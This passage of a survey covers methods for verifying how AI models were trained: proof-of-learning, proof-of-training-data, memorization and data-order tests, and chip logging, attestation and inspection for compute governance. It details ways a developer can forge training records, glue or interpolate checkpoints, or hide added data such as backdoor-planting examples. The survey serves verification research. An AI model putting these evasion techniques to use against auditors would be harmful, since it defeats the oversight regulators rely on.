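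Another unsolved problem is choosing which updates to check. Fang and colleagues call a set of updates representative if an invalid update anywhere in the record guarantees that at least one update in the set is invalid. Checking such a set would be as good as checking the whole record. The whole record is itself representative, but nobody knows how to find a smaller set that is. The size of an update is a poor guide because it isn't evidence of whether the other updates are valid. A better guide would require knowing which updates could not have occurred unless earlier ones were correct, and researchers who study optimizers have not settled that question.

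The most fundamental question is whether having the final weights reduces the computation needed to find a valid training path to them. Every step of such a path would be genuine training, so neither a better tolerance nor a complete replay would expose it. In the one-weight model, a thief can reach the stolen weight by training, but in a deep network the thief has to reach one particular end point among many. Nobody has proved that this takes as much computation as ordinary training, and nobody has published a method that takes less. Fang and colleagues prove that a method requiring less computation would tend to produce records from a narrow set that honest training seldom yields, provided the amount of computation in honest runs does not vary too much. A verifier might one day be able to test for such records.

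They also looked for such a method. Starting from a new random model, they tried a training step on each example separately. No step brought the model closer to the stolen weights, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so reordering the data would not have helped at those points. When they altered the examples instead, the distance to the stolen weights and the training loss tended to move in opposite directions. An optimizer that used the stolen weights directly reduced the distance steadily, but the distance was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training takes. They conclude that no computationally efficient method currently exists for deep networks, although they acknowledge that experiments cannot rule one out.

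### How far apart independent runs end

Fang and colleagues compared the reference distance with the size of the weights to judge how likely a thief would be to arrive at the stolen weights by chance. Independently trained ResNet-20 models were 71.5 apart on average, while a single model's weights had a norm (distance from zero) of only 55.5. For ResNet-50, the figures were 58.1 and 44.6.

Two vectors of length 55.5 at right angles are 78.5 apart. A distance of 71.5 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so the models' weights had little in common. A thief who trains independently therefore has practically no chance of reproducing the stolen weights, and must use the stolen weights themselves to make the false record.

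The infinitesimal attack covers the distance with hardly any computation, so the distance does not measure how hard forgery is for someone who has the weights. It also does not show that the models behave differently, because reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output.

### A tolerance that limits direction

Fang and colleagues propose making the tolerance depend on the update. If g is the update in the record and g′ is the one the verifier gets, the segment passes only if

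‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where the double bars denote length. This limits the difference in direction as well as in size. With α = 1, the difference must be shorter than both updates, which keeps the angle between them below 60 degrees. The reasoning is that honest noise should seldom turn an update far from the direction of training, since training would otherwise fail.

In the one-weight example, the thief's record moves by 0.0005 and the replay by 0.000006, so the tolerance shrinks to 0.000006 and the segment fails. In the honest record's second segment, the two movements are 0.4617 and 0.4618, so a difference of 0.0001 passes easily. Fang and colleagues found that the new rule rejected both the infinitesimal updates and Zhang and colleagues' records. In all five runs, it accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than usual.

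Nguyen and colleagues use a relative error that works on a similar principle. It should also catch infinitesimal updates, since the replay reproduces almost none of the recorded movement, but they did not test this.

No one seems to have published an attack aimed specifically at the adaptive tolerance. It is still loose, since in the one-weight model a recorded movement could be almost twice as large as the replayed one and pass. It also doesn't protect against a rigged training program, because the verifier would reproduce the rigged steps.

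### Formal criteria for honest records

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) set out to cover attacks that include a rigged training program in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Jia and colleagues had dismissed the attack of adding a loss term that pulls the model towards the stolen weights, because the verifier would see the term. Chang and colleagues reply that a prover may submit its training method as an executable program, in which such a term is hard to spot. The run then needs fewer epochs than honest training and replays correctly.

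They also broke a different kind of scheme, which checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints and never sees the training data. They gave the forger the full dataset and the original starting weights, which the scheme's designers had not allowed. They also saved a checkpoint every five epochs instead of every one. The forger optimized backwards from the stolen ResNet-18 to the starting weights. The honest and false records had the same values for five properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller for honest records, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the false one.

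To avoid answering attacks one at a time, Chang and colleagues divide the ones that matter into two types. In the first, the forger uses realistic data but manipulates the training algorithm. In the second, it invents the checkpoints and has no realistic data that could have produced them. Their analysis rests on two assumptions about cost:

- A forger cannot reach the target model from an honest start more cheaply than the owner did, unless its training algorithm uses the target model.
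- Finding data that produce a chosen update costs more than running the training step, unless the algorithm gives the same output for any data.

From these they derive a criterion based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If D is the training data and T the series of checkpoints, then for manipulated algorithms

I(D; T) > I(D_forged; T_forged)

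Realistic training data should be harder to recover from a forged record than from an honest one, because the stolen weights partly or wholly replace the data's influence on the forged path. The same test should catch the second type, because any data that fit invented checkpoints would look unlike real training data.

The verifier cannot calculate mutual information for objects this large, so it tries to recover the data. Without needing the original training data, it creates a small set of artificial images and adjusts them until training on them roughly reproduces stretches of the recorded path. It then trains new models on these images and measures their accuracy on real test data. Among competing provers, the one whose record yields the highest accuracy wins.

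Chang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three networks and seven false records, including some made with tiny learning rates. With the largest artificial sets, of 500 and 1,000 images, the honest record always scored higher accuracy than the false ones, though sometimes only slightly. Its accuracy was 1.07 times that of the best false record for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 1.41 times for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. With 10 or 100 images on CIFAR-10, a false record scored higher than the honest one in every reported setting. The false record made by secretly pulling training towards the stolen weights was usually the hardest to detect.

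No one seems to have published a successful attack on this scheme. However, its two assumptions nearly presuppose a solution to the problem that Fang and colleagues left open. Chang and colleagues also say that their implementation lacks a strict security proof and has not been tested on language models. A regulator would have further difficulty using the scheme, because it picks the best of several rival records, and a regulator usually has one company's record and no honest rival to compare it with.

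### Chained watermarks

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces replay with watermarks. The prover embeds a watermark, a hidden pattern of bits, in the weights at successive stages of training. Each stage's pattern comes from a hash of the previous stage's checkpoint, combined with the owner's identity and a secret number from the verifier. The prover trains until 99% of the bits are readable, saves a checkpoint, and begins the next stage with a new pattern.

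To check a stage, the verifier takes two neighbouring checkpoints, computes the expected pattern from the earlier one and reads the actual pattern from the later one. It accepts if at least 70% of the bits match and the model is accurate enough on a public test set. This requires no training data and little computation. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, checking the watermarks took about 0.9 minutes, compared with 77 minutes for replaying the training.

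Deng and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks do not apply, because checkpoints invented by interpolation would lack the right patterns and the verifier has no replay tolerance to exploit. They did not run those attacks, but they did test two new ones. Overwriting selected weights directly took little computation, but it usually damaged accuracy enough for the verifier to reject the model. Fine-tuning the whole model to insert a new watermark kept accuracy close to the original, and typically more than 95% of the forger's bits were readable, so the forger's pattern could pass the check.

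Deng and colleagues count this attack as a failure because the owner's watermark usually survived alongside the new one and the attack took 1.03 to 4.5 times as long as honest training. But in 4 of the 24 settings they tested, the match with the owner's pattern fell below the 70% that the verifier requires. The lowest match was 64%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. In those four settings, the attack took 1.7 to 2.7 times as long as honest training.

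No one appears to have published an independent break of PoLO. Under PoLO's definition, an attack counts as a break only if it takes fewer resources than honest training. That suits a marketplace for models, but not a regulator facing a company willing to use extra resources to cheat. The check also doesn't use the training data, loss function or learning rate, so a company could embed every watermark correctly and still have trained on undeclared data.

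## Verifying which data a model was trained on (2021 to 2026)

A replay shows that the recorded batches lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the prover used them, because other batches might have led to nearly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues based an attack they call forging on this gap. The prover keeps its genuine checkpoints and changes only the data named in the record.

### Forging

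In the one-weight model, two different examples moved the weight from 1 to 1.4. A prover that trained on one could record the other instead, and the replay would still match exactly.

Thudi and colleagues studied machine unlearning, which means removing a person's data from a model after the person withdraws consent. The sure way is to retrain without the data, but that is expensive. A company could instead take its old training record, replace the batches that contained the person's data, and present the result as the record of a new run. Unlike a thief with only the final weights, the company has every checkpoint, so it needs to fake only a few steps.

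Large batches make this easier because a batch's gradient is an average. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of σ², the average over b examples has a variance of σ²/b. The chance that a batch's gradient is further than ε from the mean gradient is at most σ²/(b · ε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10% for batches of 1,000. The gradients of two independent batches are therefore both within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 81% of the time. For batches of 100,000, this rises to at least 99.8%.

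To carry out the attack, the forger draws many batches that leave out the unwanted example, computes the update each would give, and keeps the batch whose update is closest to the original. Using LeNet-5 and 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues got errors below 0.0001, and about 0.000001 with batches of 1,000 images. The error stayed below 0.0001 even when the search could use only 1,000 of the images. They also prove that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that an entirely different dataset can forge. The proof assumes the forger can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data from the same source, so it is far from a practical method.

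Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used forging to deny that a model was trained on a particular example. Outsiders can test for this with membership inference, which checks whether a model is unusually good at predicting the example. The owner can respond with a forged training record that omits it. Kong and colleagues reused forged batches for many examples, which made forging over a thousand times faster than repeating the original search for each one. They tested networks with between 61,700 and 5.75 million weights, and counted a forged record as valid if it led to nearly the same weights and did not change the membership test results. They could produce a valid record for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

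The method fails for outliers, because nothing else in the dataset has a similar gradient. This may help a regulator looking for unusual material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, more than a novelist whose book was one of many thousands. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic scheme for proving unlearning, also counts replacements of a different size as forgery, since only the update has to match.

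### How close a forged batch comes

The verifier has to compare a forged update's error, even one as small as 0.000001, with the error of an honest replay. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* measured both on four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forged updates' errors were usually at least 10,000 times as large as the worst honest replay's. With bfloat16, a two-byte number format common in training large language models, they were still about 100 times as large.

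Replacing one example in a batch of 100 is much easier. With bfloat16, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than the error in honest training. The size of the error depended mainly on how well the model already predicted the example. A well-predicted example has a small gradient, so the forger can swap it for another with little effect. But the forger has to replace the example every time it occurs, including early in training, when its gradient is often large.

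These results assume that the verifier knows how large honest errors are, and their size depends on the hardware. For LeNet-5, replays on the same type of graphics processor differed by about 10⁻⁸, and replays on a different type by 10⁻⁷. Deterministic settings reduced the first figure to zero but raised the second to 10⁻⁶. A verifier that set its threshold at 10⁻⁸ after testing its own machines would reject an honest prover that had used a different type of processor.

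*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and co-authors, gives conditions under which no other data could have produced exactly the same update. A verifier can check these conditions at any checkpoint, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. In a talk on the work, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data. The verifier must allow no error when recomputing the update, which requires the original software, random seeds and type of hardware. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* considers this requirement unrealistic as a general rule, and notes that the proof covers only the known ways of forging.

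It therefore treats exact forging as a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions if pixels and labels can be any numbers, but real images need whole-number pixels from 0 to 255 and one definite label. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that finding solutions that meet these constraints is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) instead analyzes approximate forging, and bounds the volume of data that could replace a given example within a tolerance. Its analysis assumes smooth loss functions, which many real networks lack.

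Forging is thus a weaker threat than it first appeared, at least when the verifier replays the affected step with a well-chosen threshold. But the evidence comes from small networks, and no one seems to have published a comparable test on a large language model.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues aimed for proof-of-training-data, which is stricter than proof-of-learning. The protocol has to resist any computationally feasible cheat, even one more expensive than honest training, because a company that trained on forbidden data might spend that much searching for a harmless dataset that appears to explain its weights.

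The prover gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier runs tests that need little compute on every segment, then replays the suspicious segments and a few random ones. It divides the reproduction error from each replay by the average distance the weights moved, which makes it hard to exploit the error tolerance as attacks on proof-of-learning do. Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristics and do not claim that the tests meet the strict definition.

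### A random seed made from the data

A forger benefits from choosing data after it knows the weights. It can also benefit from choosing the starting weights, as Zhang and colleagues' attack showed. Choi and colleagues remove both choices by calculating the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a cryptographic hash, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The prover picks s_rand, a 32-bit random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public pseudorandom generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in this order form the validation set, which the prover leaves out of training.

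Suppose a dataset has four texts, A to D, and the seed puts them in the order C, A, D, B. The prover trains in that order and later wants to claim that A was a different text. Changing even one comma in A changes its hash and therefore the seed. The new seed might give the order B, D, A, C, along with different starting weights. The genuine checkpoints would match neither the new order nor the new weights. To get matching checkpoints, the prover would have to retrain on the changed dataset, which would produce a different model.

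A prover could also try to prepare the data in advance, but it would need examples that push the model in the desired direction whatever its weights are. Choi and colleagues say no one knows how to make such examples. The remaining option is to try different seeds until honest training happens to end near the desired weights.

This works for simple models. For example, every run of the one-weight model ends near 3, so almost any seed will do. For deep networks, Choi and colleagues argue informally that it has almost no chance of working. The units in a layer can be in any order without affecting the output, and for 1,000 units the number of possible orders has 2,568 digits. Random starting weights favour none of these orders, so training is equally likely to end at any of the rearranged versions. If most of those versions lie far apart, the chance of landing near a particular one is tiny.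 No one has proved in general that they lie far apart, and the assumption is false for some networks, such as one whose training always drives every weight to zero.

A prover could still invent a harmless dataset, calculate its seed, record the correct starting weights, and then continue with checkpoints from a different run. The verifier therefore also needs a way to tell whether the checkpoints came from training on the declared data in the declared order.

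### What a model has just memorized

Replaying every segment would answer this but would cost as much as training. Choi and colleagues found that a cheaper test is possible because language models briefly become better at predicting texts they have just seen. They measure the effect for an example d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average of L(d′, W) over the validation set − L(d, W)

where L is the loss and d′ runs over the validation examples. M is positive if the model predicts the training example better than a typical text it has never seen. The change in M from one checkpoint to the next shows when the model learned the example. Suppose the average validation loss is 3.3 at one checkpoint and 3.2 at the next, while the loss on a training text falls from 3.3 to 3.1. M rises from 0 to 0.1, which suggests that the text was in the segment between them.

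Single texts vary too much to prove anything, so the verifier tests the declared order on many. It samples texts that the prover says it used in a segment and counts how many have a larger change in M than the median training text. If the declared order were false, about half would, and a count of 65 or more out of 100 would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The test identifies the segment in which the model saw a text, but not the text's exact place within it, so the prover has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

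Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset, and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, the model had memorized each segment of data best at the checkpoint saved right after training on it, and this memorization then faded. They found the same pattern in a run that used the same data twice.

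They also examined versions of Pythia with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging for checking much larger ones. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

The tests used 1% of the examples in each segment. For each sampled example, the verifier computes about four losses, including those needed for comparison. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same example, so the total is 4 · 1% / 3, or about 1.3% of the original training computation. Replays require additional computation.

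### Gluing, interpolation, addition and subtraction

Choi and colleagues then made four kinds of false record for GPT-2.

| False record | Checks that expose it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs glued together | Distance between checkpoints; memorization of earlier data | Memorization of the newest data alone |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Memorization of the declared data | Distance between checkpoints; validation loss |
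| Undeclared data added | Replay; distance between checkpoints, if the addition is large and concentrated | Memorization of the declared data |
| Declared data left out | A limit on the share skipped, followed by replay | A test of whether the model memorized any of the segment |

Gluing joins the start of one training run to the end of another, so the prover never has to declare the data the second run used before the join. Choi and colleagues switched runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed abruptly at the join, as in Jia and colleagues' earlier test, and the model after the join showed no sign of training on the data segments supposedly used earlier.

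The prover can hide the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, each a weighted average of the checkpoints before and after it. In the experiment, well-chosen averages made the validation loss curve smooth and believable. But these checkpoints had not been trained on any data, and the memorization test detected them using 1% of the examples. The prover could briefly train each one on the declared data to create the missing signs of memorization. Choi and colleagues expect this to change the weights enough to attract attention, but they did not test it.

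Data addition, in which the prover trains on undeclared data as well as everything it declares, is harder to catch. The verifier can't test for memorization of texts it has never seen, and the model memorizes the declared texts as usual. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to a single training segment, and the memorization test showed no difference from an honest run. However, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and replaying it without the extra data produced clearly different weights.

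The verifier must still pick the right segment to replay. If the prover adds data throughout training, a few random replays will probably find some. If it adds a lot to one segment, the unusual movement reveals the addition. But neither check would catch a modest addition to a few segments. This is a serious gap for schemes that depend on no other data having been used. For example, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to companies and check that they had used nothing else.

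Data subtraction means that the prover skips some of the declared data. It might do so to save money, or to avoid safety training that a rule requires. It might also remove as much as it secretly adds, so that the weights move a normal distance. To detect this, the verifier looks for declared texts that the model seems not to have learned. It finds the change in M that separates the lowest tenth of validation texts from the rest, and calculates what share of the declared texts falls below it. Dividing this share by the validation share gives an upper limit on the fraction skipped:

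λ = (share of declared texts below the line) / (share of validation texts below the line)

If 2% of the declared texts fall below the line, compared with 10% of the validation texts, λ is 0.2 and the prover can have skipped at most about a fifth of the declared texts. This is because skipped texts should fall below the line about as often as validation texts, since the model has seen neither. In simulations that left out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, λ consistently distinguished honest segments from incomplete ones, even when only 5% was missing. A high λ doesn't prove that anything is missing, so the verifier would then replay the segment.

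### What the protocol leaves open

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect small additions of data, such as a few copyrighted works or examples that plant a backdoor. It also misses small direct changes to the weights, which could serve the same purpose. A prover might hide larger changes by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. Combinations of attacks might defeat tests that catch each attack separately.

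A small amount of added data can corrupt a language model. Liu and Sharma cite research showing that the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes with the size of the dataset. In a larger dataset they make up a smaller share, so random replays are less likely to find them.

The seed also requires a dataset that exists before training begins. If data arrive in large batches over time, the prover can calculate a new seed for each batch. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data, so that data can't be hashed in advance. The same is true when several models train together. The protocol could cover the initial training of a language model on text, but not a later stage of reinforcement learning.

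The verifier sees the training data, weights and code, and needs hardware that can approximately reproduce the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The prover would hand over only hashes beforehand. If the verifier cannot afford the hardware, the prover could repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save more checkpoints, which would divide the segment into pieces small enough for the verifier to check. Choi and colleagues did not try either arrangement.

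### Traces of training order in the finished model

The memorization test needs checkpoints from throughout the run. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that the finished model keeps a faint trace of the entire order in which it saw its training data. Models tend to predict texts they saw late in training slightly better than those they saw early. (A palimpsest is a manuscript on which earlier writing shows through the later.)

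They built this into a test of whether one model derives from another. The tester takes texts from a known training run, measures how well the suspect model predicts each one, and calculates the rank correlation between these measurements and the texts' positions in the run. If the developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model has nothing to do with that run, any correlation is due to chance. The tester can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least as strong, whatever the data contain. Few statistical tests of training data control the risk of false accusations so tightly.

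The correlations were only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many texts. Comparing the suspect model with an unrelated one reduced the number of texts needed about tenfold, because it corrects for some texts being easier for any model to predict. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and all but six gave a p-value of at most about one in a hundred million. In one model from OLMo, another open family, the order of the first epoch was still detectable after training on 2.3 trillion more tokens.

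The test also revealed an error in the documentation of a published Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The documentation said the model had trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its predictions matched the data order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The wrong label was presumably a mistake, but a verifier with both data orders could use the same test to challenge a deliberate lie.

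To use the test on a developer's claim, a verifier needs at least part of the ordered data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose only the relative order of its Wikipedia articles. The order must also be random and fixed before training. Otherwise a dishonest developer could sort any collection of texts by how well its model predicts them and present the result as its training order. Generating the random order from a seed calculated from the data would prevent this. Even then, a strong correlation would show that the model had learned the declared texts in roughly the declared order, but it would not rule out training on other data.

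### Tests of these methods in 2026

Liu and Sharma compared Choi and colleagues' statistical check with their own system, which fingerprints the weights at every step and replays a small random sample of the steps. They secretly replaced, added or removed training sequences and measured how often each method detected the changes. The statistical check was reasonably fast but could not reliably detect additions. Liu and Sharma's system, replaying 1% of the steps, almost always detected all three kinds of change when the change was large enough to poison a model.

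The result confirms a weakness that Choi and colleagues had reported themselves. It applies only to their statistical check, and the full protocol also includes replays. But the verifier was meant to use the low-compute tests to choose which segments to replay, and these tests help little when someone spreads a small addition across the run. Liu and Sharma avoid the problem by recording every step, which also lets them determine exactly whether a given text was in the training data.

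*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows that cryptography alone doesn't remove the problem either. It examines a scheme in which a developer proves, without revealing the data, that it trained with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. The proof shows that the developer followed the training procedure correctly, but the developer still chooses the dataset. Duplicating data points can therefore undermine the privacy claim while the proof remains valid. The paper suggests that each person in the dataset could sign their own record with a separate key, which would prevent such duplication. This might work for medical records but is unlikely to work for trillions of words from the web.

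## Evidence of training from chips and data centres (2023 to 2026)

Replays and memorization tests start from a record that the prover supplies, so they can't reveal training that the prover left out of it. But a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A verifier who knows which chips a company has and what each was doing can work out whether enough chip time is left over for undeclared training.

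### Shavit's plan for logging and inspecting chips

Shavit set out a detailed design for this in 2023. It covers the specialized AI chips in data centres and leaves consumer hardware alone. It works as follows:

1. Governments follow every AI chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory of who owns which chip.
2. Firmware on the chip (its built-in, low-level software) interrupts the chip at random moments, copies the model weights in its memory, and hashes them. The owner stores the copy. The hash goes into memory that only the firmware can write to, or to a server that the verifier trusts.
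3. The owner keeps a training record for every run and gives the verifier hashes of it.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, and read the logged hashes.
5. For each logged hash, the owner must produce a training record that leads to those weights. The two sides replay part of it on a cluster that both of them trust.
6. If the record passes, the verifier checks whether the run broke a rule.

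The interruptions come at random times so that the owner can't load harmless weights just before one. A large model doesn't fit on a single chip, so each snapshot contains only a slice of the weights. An inspector can't tell from the slice alone how big the model is or what it is for. But the slice contains millions of numbers that hardly any other training run would produce, so the owner has to either show the true record or forge one.

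The plan therefore depends on records that the company can't forge. Shavit leaves open how to produce such records, and Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data only partly solves the problem. It helps the verifier that the company must commit to its record without knowing which tests the verifier will use. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

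The firmware also has to find the weights, which is hard because different training programs store them in different parts of memory. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software that has no weights to log. Until someone can reliably tell such work from training, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only those that the owner had agreed to have monitored. Owners would also need to keep records of small runs, because a slice of weights doesn't show whether the run was small or large.

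### How many chips to inspect

A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors can check a sample. Let H be the number of operations in the run, a the number a chip performs in a day, T the length of the run in days, and C the number of chips the company owns. The run needs at least H / (aT) chips. If each chip logs f snapshots a day on average, the probability that a chip used for T_m days has logged at least one is 1 − e^(−f · T_m). The probability that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and has a snapshot to prove it is then

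q = H / (aTC) · (1 − e^(−f · T_m))

where T_m is the time between rounds of inspection. By the same reasoning as for randomly chosen segments of a record, detection with probability p takes

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

inspections, spread over the length of the run.

In one of Shavit's cases, the run takes 9.9 · 10^24 operations, and the company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each H100 performs up to 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 · 10^19 a day. The run therefore needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. With a snapshot every ten days on average and inspections every 30 days, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so q = 0.00314 · 0.95, or about 0.003. A 90% chance of detecting the run then requires 771 chip inspections a year, or about 63 every 30 days.

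Larger runs are easier to catch. For a run of 1.27 · 10^26 operations, 60 inspections a year are enough. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, and using more chips for a shorter time raises it.

However, snapshots from the first H operations can't prove a violation, because the company could have stopped there and stayed within the limit. The formula's guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least 2H operations. To catch runs that barely exceed the limit, the verifier would have to halve H in the formula, which doubles the number of inspections.

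Several companies could also pool their chips, each contributing only a small share. The verifier would then have to sample from all the chips in the world. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching the same run would take 232,000 inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That would double the number of inspectors needed, but the agency would still be fairly small.

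### How a chip attests to its software

The verifier also has to know that a chip ran the logging firmware. Attestation provides evidence of this and can provide evidence about the training program. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this works on the H100. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that carries a valid signature. To check a chip, a verifier typically sends it a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The chip returns a report containing that number and hashes of its firmware and settings, signed with a key that traces back to the factory. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes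 match the expected software. The training program starts on the server's main processor (CPU), which needs its own trusted execution environment to attest to that program.

The report is more useful if the training program hashes everything it reads and writes. A signed report can then link the starting weights, the code, the dataset's Merkle root and the final weights. The verifier doesn't have to repeat any training or see the data, and the hashes must match exactly, so there is no margin of error for a forger to exploit. If the program also generates the random starting weights, the report covers the whole run. If the company trains the model further on another machine, the released weights will no longer match the hash in the report.

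But a hash doesn't show what is in a dataset. To find out, the verifier has to inspect the data or trust another program to inspect it. A report about one model also doesn't rule out that another exists.

Frontier training also uses far more chips than these systems were first built for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that trusted execution on GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) did not yet support jobs that run on several GPUs at once, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In January 2026 Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. Verifying a frontier run would require reports from many such racks and evidence of how they were connected.

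### Attesting to properties of data and models

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) introduced property attestation, which lets a company show a regulator a single fact about its training data without revealing the data. The company might have to show, for example, that the data reflect the diversity of the population. The method combines a statistical inference about the data with a cryptographic protocol.

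*Laminator*, by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), uses trusted execution environments to verify properties of a dataset, a training process, a finished model or a single output. A program inside the environment measures the property, and the hardware signs the result. This takes much less computation than cryptographic proofs.

The result is accurate only if the program and the labels are. If a company mislabels the people in its dataset, the program will count them wrongly and the hardware will sign the wrong total. Some properties are also hard to write a program for. Counting the texts from a given website is simple, but there is no agreed way to calculate whether a dataset would help someone build a weapon.

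Trusted execution can also help in federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a coordinator. The coordinator can't see the data, so a participant could send made-up updates. *A Training-Integrity Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Trusted Execution Environment* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2020) uses trusted hardware to detect participants who don't follow the agreed training procedure. A participant could still run the correct procedure on false data.

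### Counting computation

A verifier checking a rule about the size of training runs may need to know only how much computation the chips did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. The chip would measure its own activity, for instance by counting clock cycles, and sign the readings with a key that the chip's owner cannot read.

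*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how a verifier could use such figures. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. The verifier checks the register, partly by re-running some of the declared jobs. The company then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company can account for 7 million of them, 200,000 remain. Each H100 performs at most 3.6 · 10^18 operations an hour, so the unexplained hours allow at most 7.2 · 10^23 operations. That is far below 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But if the same gap recurs every month, the total reaches 10^25 operations in 14 months. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps over long periods and across all of the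 company's sites.

The verifier must also distinguish training from other work, such as answering users' questions. Ansari cites classifiers that used measurements such as power use and network traffic to recognize training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything. A dishonest operator could add pointless calculations or split the run between data centres, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against such tricks.

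O'Gara and colleagues also discuss ways to verify where a chip is and how many chips are working together. The table compares what the H100 already has with what these mechanisms would still need.

| What the chips could report | Already available with H100s | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and operations | Counters for operations, memory use and power | Counters that the owner cannot alter, with signed readings |
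| Type of work | Power and network data that cloud providers collect | Classifiers that deliberate disguise cannot fool |
| Location | Secret keys and attestation | Servers to measure distance, and stronger protection for the keys |
| Cluster size | Management software; an encrypted link to the CPU | Encrypted links between chips, or another secure way to identify connected chips |
| Data, architecture and training method | Attestation for small jobs | Secure monitoring and attestation across a whole cluster |

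To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the location. This helps inspectors find the chips listed in the directory, but it provides no information about training.

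Cluster size is harder to verify because a server or network switch can detect only the devices directly connected to it. If every chip encrypted its traffic, whoever controlled the keys could tell which chips were able to communicate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a few compromised devices could secretly pass averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters.

### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

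The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee project, or FlexHEG, aims to build hardware that could verify much more. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could record, sign and encrypt it. The design would be public so rival governments could check it for backdoors.

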